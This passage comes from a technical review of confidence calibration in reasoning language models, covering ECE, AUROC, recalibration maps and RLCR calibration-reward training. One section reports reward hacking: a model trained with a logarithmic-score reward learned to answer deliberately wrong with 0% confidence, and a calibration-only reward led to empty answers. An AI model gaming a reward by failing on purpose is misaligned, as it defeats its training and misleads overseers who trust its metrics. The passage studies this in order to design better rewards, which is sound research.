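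The clearest evidence that overconfidence grows with reasoning effort comes from questions the models got wrong at every effort level. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals mean confidence, so both models became more confident, on average, in their wrong answers.

This is a real problem for anyone who relies on those answers, but the analysis excludes every question that the extra reasoning helped the model solve. An invented example shows how calibration can improve overall and still get worse on the failures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states the same confidence on all of them:

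| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 60 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 85% |
| ECE, all questions | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ECE, the 40 questions wrong both times | 0.80 | 0.85 |

To judge whether the extra reasoning made confidence more useful, we would also need to know whether confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones, but Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC or any other measure of discrimination.

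Some of the evidence isn't limited to failures. Across all the questions, higher effort moved more answers into the top confidence bands, and accuracy fell within some of those bands, such as the 90% to 95% band. A user who trusted every answer in that band would therefore have accepted a larger share of errors at high effort, even though the model was more accurate overall.

In other experiments, confidence in wrong answers went down. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions, cutting off its reasoning trace at a fixed number of tokens or adding "Wait" if it was about to stop early. Accuracy rose from 41% with no reasoning to 63% with between 100 and 500 tokens. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. Finlay and colleagues' trained models also became slightly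 less confident after writing a trace that led to a wrong answer.

These results don't contradict the rise that Mei and colleagues measured. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, whereas the models in Mei and colleagues' comparison, o3-mini and Claude, already reasoned at low effort. A few hundred tokens may be enough for a model to raise the obvious doubts, and further reasoning may mostly add arguments for its answer. The two studies also averaged over different errors. Mei and colleagues followed the same failed questions through every effort level, while Podolak and Verma averaged over whatever the model got wrong at each budget.

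### Facts to remember and answers to work out

The effect of reasoning effort in Mei and colleagues' study also depended on the questions. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more. A model can work out the answers to many of GPQA's graduate-level science questions, but SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, such as who received a particular award in 2010. If the model never learned the name, it can't find it by reasoning longer, but it can come up with reasons to support a guess.

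Competition mathematics is at the other extreme, because nearly all the work is calculation. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and the same version of R1, on 30 such problems with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. It measured confidence as the probability of the answer tokens. R1's average confidence in its correct answers rose with the budget, even as it got more problems right.

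Jurayj and colleagues then tried selective answering, accepting only answers above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, longer traces led the models to answer more problems, although accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell. Under a scoring rule that deducts one point for each wrong answer, both models did much better with this threshold than when they answered everything. R1 also clearly outperformed s1 at large budgets under this rule, though their scores without the penalty were similar.

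This is good evidence that a larger budget helps a model decide which problems to answer, but weaker evidence that the larger budget helps the model recognize mistakes in a finished solution. Answer-token probability is close to 1 once a trace has settled on an answer, so a low value at 500 tokens may mean only that the cutoff interrupted the calculation. There are also only 30 problems, so one answer changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

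Reasoning can make confidence more reliable even on questions that test facts rather than calculation, because it can help a model detect that it lacks a fact. On Podolak and Verma's fact questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but it raised AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.66 to 0.84.

Podolak and Verma call this better calibration, but AUROC measures only the ranking. For the full set of questions, their rounded figures at 63% accuracy imply an average confidence of

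0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.80 = 0.89,

which is 26 points too high. Reasoning can evidently improve discrimination a great deal and still leave a model badly overconfident. Studies that report only ECE and studies that report only AUROC can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* measures how well a model guesses scientists' confidence, rather than how reliable its confidence in its own answers is, so it supports the pessimistic side less directly than it seems to. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess the hidden labels. As the model's reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence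 rose from 6% to 21.3%. A similar test on substances that may cause cancer gave a similar result.

A model's guess of "high" describes the strength of the evidence, and the model could be only 50% sure of that guess. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask the model how sure it was, so their study shows that reasoning can bias a judgment but doesn't show that it makes a model worse at predicting its own errors. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the reasoning budget grew. It was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, the standard error of each figure is nearly 3 points, so the early gain could be chance.

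Letting the model search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that information matters more than reasoning. That may well be true, but the published reports print the label right after each statement, so the model could have found the labels by searching.

### A trace that tests its answer

How the model uses its extra tokens probably matters more than how many it writes. Yoon and colleagues tested this by editing traces from the same version of R1. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, remove either hedging phrases, such as "I think" and "maybe", or all passages in which R1 explored alternatives and backtracked. R1 then gave its answer and confidence again, based on the edited trace. In another condition, they removed only the closing passage in which R1 assessed its own confidence.

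| Trace that R1 used | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy hardly differed among the versions with a trace, but a trace with only the argument for the final answer left R1 about as badly calibrated as no trace. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference.

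The edits don't fully isolate the effect of considering alternatives. In the paper's example, the version without alternatives also lacks the original's hedging and is much shorter. Removing the hedging alone accounts for about half of the increase in ECE. AUROC helps separate the two effects, because removing hedging raised it while removing alternatives lowered it. Hedging seems to lower confidence overall, and considering alternatives seems to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

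Two further experiments support this explanation. Yoon and colleagues stopped traces after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' Brier scores on NonambigQA improved as the trace went on, while the chat models' scores ended slightly worse than they started. They also gave chat models three of R1's traces as examples. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE of the chat model GLM-4 from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. A model evidently doesn't need special training to benefit from this way of reasoning, although the examples may have taught it to hedge as well as to consider alternatives.

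In many traces, the model doesn't test its answer this way. As described earlier, models often settle on an answer early and spend the rest of the trace justifying it. If o3-mini did this on the questions it kept getting wrong, more effort would have given it more arguments for the same mistake, and its confidence would have risen. Mei and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, comparing the model to people, who grow more confident with more time to think even when their answer stays the same. But they didn't check whether the traces followed this pattern.

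A further experiment tested whether a second reading could reverse the loss of calibration. A fresh session of the same model received the question, the trace and the answer, and rated its confidence in the answer without being allowed to change it. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on the three hardest question sets rose slightly when the instruction was neutral, but fell, especially on SimpleQA, when the model was told to find flaws in the trace. In one case, a model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On the second reading, it noted that the date was a guess based on biographical details and lowered its confidence to 20%.

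Re-examination improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95%. Even the improvements may not have come from finding real errors. Telling a model to look for flaws could lower its confidence in every answer, which would improve ECE on a set like SimpleQA, where all the models got less than 40% right. On StrategyQA, where the models were much more accurate, the harshest instruction slightly worsened ECE.

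### Reading out a belief or discovering one

Podolak and Verma ask where a model's stated confidence comes from. A model might have a hidden estimate of whether it is right and report it, or it might learn how uncertain it is only by writing out possible answers in its trace. They argue for the second view because R1's stated confidence was almost uninformative without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.56, but its AUROC rose to about 0.85 with 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

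Another experiment tested whether the trace alone contained the signal. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read R1's trace, listed the possible answers and predicted which one R1 would give. A more even spread of its prediction across the options counted as greater uncertainty in R1. With the longest traces, this measure reached an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the AUROC for R1's own confidence.

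The second reader had unintended help, because the instructions for making the list also required including the correct answer. If R1's trace had never mentioned that answer, the list gained an extra option, which could make the prediction look more uncertain on questions that R1 got wrong. R1 was also prompted to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so its traces may have contained more signs of doubt than usual.

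Even without these problems, the result wouldn't rule out a hidden estimate. If a hidden estimate made R1 write "I'm not sure", another model could read the doubt in the text just as easily. The test without reasoning is also unfavorable to R1, which was trained to reason before answering. Even so, its confidence without reasoning was better than chance on fact questions, at 0.66.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence for a hidden estimate. Gemma had apparently evaluated its short trivia answers before it reached the request for a rating, without writing any reasoning. The most likely explanation combines the two views: a model starts with a rough internal estimate, and considering other answers in its trace gives it more information to improve that estimate.

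## Can confidence be corrected with checked answers?

Khaitan and colleagues' forecasts about open conjectures would have been nearly calibrated if someone had subtracted 0.5 from each of them, but nobody knew the right amount in advance. Recalibration estimates a correction of this kind from answers that someone has already checked, then applies it to new ones. The model itself stays the same. The procedure has four steps:

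1. Collect the model's answers to questions like those it will face in use, along with its raw confidence p in each.
2. Check each answer, recording c = 1 if it is right and c = 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit a function, or map, that turns p into a corrected confidence q.
4. Test the map on checked answers that played no part in the fitting.

Skipping the last step makes any map look too good, because it has partly adapted to accidents in the fitting data.

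The checker's mistakes also distort the map. If a model is right 90% of the time but the checker rejects one right answer in twenty, the map will adjust confidence toward 85.5%. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that the way researchers judge correctness strongly affects their conclusions, especially for free-text answers.

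### Curves with one or two parameters

John Platt proposed the best-known map in 1999 for an older type of classifier. Platt scaling works with log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a straight line:

logit(q) = a × logit(p) + b.

The usual choice of a and b is the pair that gives the best logarithmic score on the checked answers.

Suppose a model's answers stated at 90% are right 70% of the time, and those stated at 99% are right 85% of the time. The stated log odds are 2.197 and 4.595, and the observed ones are 0.847 and 1.735. The line through both points has

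a = (1.735 − 0.847) / (4.595 − 2.197) = 0.37

b = 0.847 − 0.37 × 2.197 = 0.03.

A stated confidence of 95% has log odds of 2.944, which the map converts to 0.03 + 0.37 × 2.944 = 1.12, the log odds of a probability of about 75%. This estimate doesn't require checking any answers stated at 95%, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that a straight line fits.

Temperature scaling drops b and fits a single number T:

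logit(q) = logit(p) / T.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced temperature scaling for classifiers of images and documents. The method lowered one image classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3% and beat more flexible methods on most of the paper's image tests.

Those historical results don't carry over to stated confidence. An image classifier gives a probability to each of K options, and temperature scaling divides all K scores by T, so a high T pushes every probability toward 1/K. A single stated confidence has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so a high T pushes it toward 1/2. If a model always states more than 50% but is right less than half the time, no temperature can correct its stated confidence.

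In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) fitted maps for 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 checked questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the school science questions right. Temperature scaling could lower its ECE only from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found that temperature scaling was generally ineffective, and that Platt scaling and the two methods described next performed about equally well.

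### Maps made of steps

Histogram binning doesn't assume a curve. It divides the confidence scale into B bins and replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of right answers there:

q = c̄(b), for every p in bin b.

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It finds the function f with the smallest

Σ (f(p) − c)²

among all functions that never decrease as p rises. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of three levels, 70%, 80% and 90%, and gets 12, 11 and 15 of them right. The shares are 60%, 55% and 75%, so the second is lower than the first. The method merges those two levels into one step at 23/40, or 57.5%, and leaves the third at 75%.

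Histogram binning can fit shapes that Platt scaling would miss, but it needs more data. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that to reach a calibration error of ε, the number of checked answers must grow roughly as 1/ε² for methods like Platt scaling and as B/ε² for histogram binning, where B is the number of bins. With ten bins, that is about ten times as fast. The paper also proposes a compromise that first fits a curve, then replaces the curve's values in each bin with their average. This needs on the order of 1/ε² + B checked answers.

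Isotonic regression has no fixed number of bins, and with little data it tends to merge many confidence levels. Shen's models used about 20 distinct levels on average, and isotonic regression reduced these to about five, or to only one in the worst cases.

### An honest average

Any strictly increasing map from the original confidence p to a corrected confidence q leaves AUROC unchanged, because p₁ > p₂ always implies q₁ > q₂. Examples include subtracting 0.5 from every forecast, Platt scaling with a positive slope a, and temperature scaling of a single confidence value.

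If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, recalibration changes every 95% to 70%. This lowers the ECE from 0.25 to zero and the Brier score from 0.273 to 0.210. But the AUROC stays at 0.5, so the corrected confidence still doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong.

Shen's study had a similar result for Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Platt scaling cut the model's ECE from 0.425 to 0.036, but its AUROC stayed at 0.468, slightly worse than random ranking.

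Step maps can change AUROC because they create ties. Temperature scaling can also change it when applied to the full list of option probabilities. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.6, but one has a single alternative at 0.4 and the other has four alternatives at 0.1 each. A temperature of 2 lowers the first answer to 0.55 and the second to 0.38. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, shows this effect in the Laya model. In one group of questions, the median confidence was 0.999 before temperature scaling, which spread the middle 80% of answers between 0.41 and 0.93.

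### How many answers to check

If a model is right 80% of the time, the share of right answers in a random sample of 200 has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. A margin of 2 points takes

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540 answers.

These figures are for one average. Measuring accuracy separately at five confidence levels, with a margin of error of 5.5 points at each, takes about 1,000 checked answers if accuracy is near 80% throughout. Platt scaling needs fewer because it pools answers from all levels, but it assumes the shape of the curve relating confidence to accuracy.

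High confidence is especially hard to verify because errors are rare. A model with a 1% error rate still gets 300 answers in a row right about 5% of the time, so 300 checked answers without a mistake don't rule out that rate. Verifying that answers given with 99.9% confidence are right 99.9% of the time requires checking thousands of them.

Recalibration can also slightly worsen a model that is already well calibrated. Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration for every pairing of model and test, but the results include an exception. Qwen2.5 14B's ECE on the science questions rose from 0.023 to 0.033 with Platt scaling and to 0.028 with isotonic regression. The model got 92% of these questions right, so its accuracy measured on 200 of them has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. A correction based on those 200 answers can easily be less accurate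 than the original confidence.

### Two biases in the calibration error

ECE can understate the calibration error that remains after correction, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have 88% confidence and are right 78% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the bin shows no gap, although confidence is off by 10 points in each half. Kumar and colleagues proved that binning never makes calibration error look larger than it is. For an image classifier after Platt scaling, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed it to be at least twice that.

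A small sample has the opposite effect and inflates ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in a bin will usually differ from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts each deviation as an error, whichever direction it goes. With ten bins of 20 answers and an accuracy near 80% in each, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.07. With 200 answers per bin, it is about 0.02. Using narrower bins to reduce the first bias makes this one worse.

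For the squared version of the error, Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each bin:

Σ (n(b)/N) × [(p̄(b) − c̄(b))² − c̄(b)(1 − c̄(b)) / (n(b) − 1)].

They proved that the number of answers needed for a reliable estimate then grows with √B instead of B. The correction removes most of the second bias but none of the first.

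Stated confidence mostly avoids the first bias, because models usually state one of a few round numbers and each number can have its own bin. Token probabilities vary continuously, so they can't be binned this way. The second bias affects both measures. An ECE of 0.03 after recalibration, measured on a few hundred answers, may be mostly due to chance, and small differences between methods at that level are weak evidence that one method is better.

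### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a model answers 500 chemistry and 500 history questions with 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 70% of the chemistry questions and 90% of the history questions right. It is overconfident in chemistry and underconfident in history, but its overall accuracy is 80%, so a correction based on confidence alone would leave its confidence unchanged.

Real models have gaps of this kind. Shen's best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first changes a stated 90% to 91%, and the second changes it to 56%. Across the 14 pairings of model and test where temperature scaling was feasible, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for everything, 0.155 with one temperature per test, and 0.072 with one per pairing. We therefore shouldn't expect a correction that suits one model on one kind of question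 to suit a different model or kind of question.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a general remedy called multicalibration. Their concern was fairness. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which might match the community's average but would harm its members who could easily repay. Multicalibration starts from a list of groups, which may overlap, and requires that for every group S and every confidence level v,

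|v − share of right answers in S with confidence v| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. (The exact definition makes an allowance for very small sets.) The method for achieving it is a loop:

1. Look for a group and a confidence level where the gap exceeds α.
2. Shift the confidence of those answers by the size of the gap.
3. Repeat until no such gap remains.

The loop has to end, because shifting confidence by a gap d on a share w of all answers lowers the Brier score by w × d², and the score can't fall below zero. In the example, the loop would lower confidence to 70% in chemistry and raise it to 90% in history. If the list also contained "questions that need a calculation", which occur in both subjects, the loop might have to adjust those too, and perhaps then chemistry again.

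This correction can also improve the ranking, unlike a map based on confidence alone. The original confidence figures were all 80%, so the AUROC was 0.5. The correction raises the AUROC to 0.656 because the subject carries information about correctness that the model's confidence left out.

Multicalibration calibrates confidence only within groups that someone has listed and that a program can recognize before knowing whether the answer is right. "Questions where the model misremembers a date" isn't such a group, and neither is one that an auditor assembles afterward from answers that turned out badly, since those may reflect bad luck. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, the number of checked answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as groups get rarer and the allowed error gets smaller.

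The groups are less obvious for language models than for borrowers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), an early application, proposed using software to cluster prompts by meaning. This avoids listing the groups by hand, but it helps only if the model's error rate differs between clusters.

### What recalibration does for reasoning models

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated five small open-weight models on math problems. Two of them were reasoning models: Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Here are their results for the average probability of the answer tokens, on school word problems and a harder set:

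| | Right (%) | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school problems | 95.8 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, harder set | 81.0 | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| R1 version, school problems | 65.0 | 0.304 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| R1 version, harder set | 32.0 | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.068 |

Recalibration works on new questions from the same set, but much of the improvement may come from learning the model's average accuracy. Before correction, Qwen3-8B's ECE equaled its share of wrong answers, 4.2% and 19.0%, so its confidence must have been almost 100% on every answer. Lowering every confidence score to the model's average accuracy would remove nearly all of the ECE.

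The fitted parameters show this more directly for another signal, P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. For the R1 version on school problems, the Platt map was

logit(q) = 0.054 × logit(p) + 0.46.

The fitted map turns a raw 50% into 61% and a raw 99% into 67%, so its output depends little on the model's raw confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) still fell from 0.315 to 0.016. For Qwen3-4B, a model without extended reasoning, one fitted slope was negative, at −0.30. That map roughly halved the ECE but reversed the ranking of the answers, giving the lowest corrected confidence to those the model had been most confident in.

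In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from 2024, Ma and colleagues also found that 50 checked answers were often enough for a large improvement, and that fewer were needed on the harder set. At the model's accuracy, 50 answers contain about 9 mistakes on the school problems and about 33 on the harder ones, so a small sample from the harder set gives more evidence about overconfidence. Ma and colleagues suggest selecting more wrong answers for the fitting. This would make the model look less accurate than it is, so the fitting would have to give each extra wrong answer less weight.

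### New questions and new versions

All of these methods assume that new answers resemble the checked ones. Ma and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by moving maps from one set of problems to another. For Llama 3.1 8B with isotonic regression, the changes they report imply these values:

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems | School problems | 0.166 | 0.056 |
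| Harder set | Harder set | 0.622 | 0.064 |
| School problems | Harder set | 0.622 | 0.413 |
| Harder set | School problems | 0.166 | 0.355 |

A map fitted to the school problems lowers confidence too little on the harder set, though this is still better than no correction. A map fitted to the harder set lowers confidence on the school problems so much that the result is worse than no correction.

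Applying one model's map to another can increase calibration error more. With Qwen3-4B's temperature, Llama's ECE on the school problems rose from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama got 82.4% of these problems right, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero. Qwen's temperature was 3.90, compared with 1.82 for Llama. The stronger flattening probably spread Llama's probability over the thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary.

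A few checked answers from the new task may correct confidence better than a map fitted on an old one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied 13 models that rated whether other models' answers were correct, and moved maps between eight tasks. Platt maps from another task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted to 16 checked answers from the new task. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the maps differ in both type and data source, and each test used only 24 answers. But the gap is large, and checking 16 answers takes little work.

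Afrin and Shihab proved that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task using only its questions and confidence scores, with no checked answers. This is because the same scores could go with different success rates. If answers given with 80% confidence might be right either 75% or 25% of the time, any corrected figure will be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases.

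Checked answers from an old task can still help on a new one if only the mix of questions has changed. Suppose 80% of the checked questions were easy and 20% hard, while the new task has 40% easy and 60% hard questions. Giving each easy question a weight of 0.5 and each hard one a weight of 3 makes the old answers resemble the new task. A map fitted with these weights will suit the new task, provided the model is right as often as before on each kind of question. In practice, the weights must be estimated. Afrin and Shihab estimated them from the wording of the questions, and the method worked in artificial tests but failed on the real tasks.

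The model can change too, sometimes without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, eight times in each month. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The experiment wasn't about confidence, but a change that large could easily invalidate a confidence correction fitted in May.

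*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of checked questions and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. Larger sets can detect smaller changes in accuracy. With two independent samples of 200 answers and an accuracy near 80%, a change of less than about 8 points could be chance. Asking the same 200 questions both times usually makes smaller changes detectable, because question difficulty no longer varies between runs.

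## Can a model be trained to state calibrated confidence?

Recalibration corrects a model's stated confidence without changing the model, and the correction often fails when the questions change. Training could instead change how the model arrives at its confidence. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers doesn't do this, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too.

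### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this idea RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)².

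The reward is one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

Stating q = p makes the last term zero and gives the model its highest average reward, so the reward favors calibrated confidence. For example, when p is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27.

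The reward also favors right answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, it earns p² on average, which increases with p. A model could avoid calibration errors by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but it would earn 0, less than it would average by stating its true confidence in any answer with some chance of being right.

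However, RLCR rewards improvement unevenly. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the average reward, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. Under correctness-only training, either improvement adds 0.05. RLCR's weaker incentive to improve on the hardest questions could slow learning there.

### Rewards that favor wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem just as suitable as the squared error. It gives the right incentive for confidence but the wrong one for answers. An honest answer then earns, on average,

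p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. In this case, the model can earn more by deliberately answering incorrectly.

Even the squared error causes this problem if it counts for too much. Doubling its weight changes the average reward for an honest answer from p² to 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The table shows what an honest model earns on average under each rule:

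| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | Logarithmic score | RLCR with the squared error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With the logarithmic score, failing on purpose beats an honest attempt until the chance of success reaches about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. If a right answer earns λ points and S(p, c) is the penalty for stating p when the outcome is c, then

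S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ must hold for every p.

For the squared error, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for a right answer is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed number of points is enough.

Damani and colleagues tested whether models exploit this. In a toy task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was always wrong, with a confidence of 0. A model trained with the logarithmic score soon chose −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. When trained with RLCR's reward, the same model made real predictions, got 34.4% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

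On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and was slightly worse calibrated. Perhaps it collapsed only with the toy prompt because that prompt described the loophole, whereas on ordinary questions the model would have had to discover by chance that deliberate errors are rewarded.

But models can also find such a loophole without a hint. When Damani and colleagues dropped the point for correctness and rewarded only calibration, the model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its ECE was again zero.

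### What RLCR achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers mixed these two paragraphs with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the 20,000 training questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The test questions kept both paragraphs.

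RLCR and correctness-only training gave similar accuracy on HotpotQA, at 62.1% and 63.0%. The table compares RLCR with several ways of getting confidence scores from the correctness-only model. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether a finished response is right. "Other tasks" is the average over six unfamiliar sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

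| | HotpotQA: AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Other tasks: AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
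| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because the correctness-only model was nearly certain of everything. If it had stated its average accuracy of 63% every time, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.233, about 85% of the way to RLCR's 0.21. Answer-token probability also had the highest AUROC, so the correctness-only model had a signal that separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. Platt scaling would preserve that ranking and could remove much of the calibration error, but the main comparison doesn't include it. For questions like those in training, fitting it on a few hundred checked answers might have worked almost as well as retraining the model.

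The evidence for RLCR is stronger on the other tasks. Its AUROC there was 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative, and it needed one model instead of two. Its ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of the correctness-only model's stated confidence but only slightly better than the classifier's 0.24, and an average error of 21 percentage points is still large.

RLCR also left some contradictions in the model's confidences on these tasks. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals did.

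When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematical problems, but the classifier ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was again better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.25 against 0.33.

RLCR models differ from correctness-only ones in two ways, because they get a different reward and also write an analysis of their uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated these by switching the analysis on and off at test time:

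| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | Tokens per answer, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis adds a smaller improvement but requires more than twice as many tokens. It may help mainly by making explicit the information already in the solution. When Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from the responses, small classifiers did better when the responses included RLCR's analyses, but a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well without them.

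### Confidence levels the model never tries

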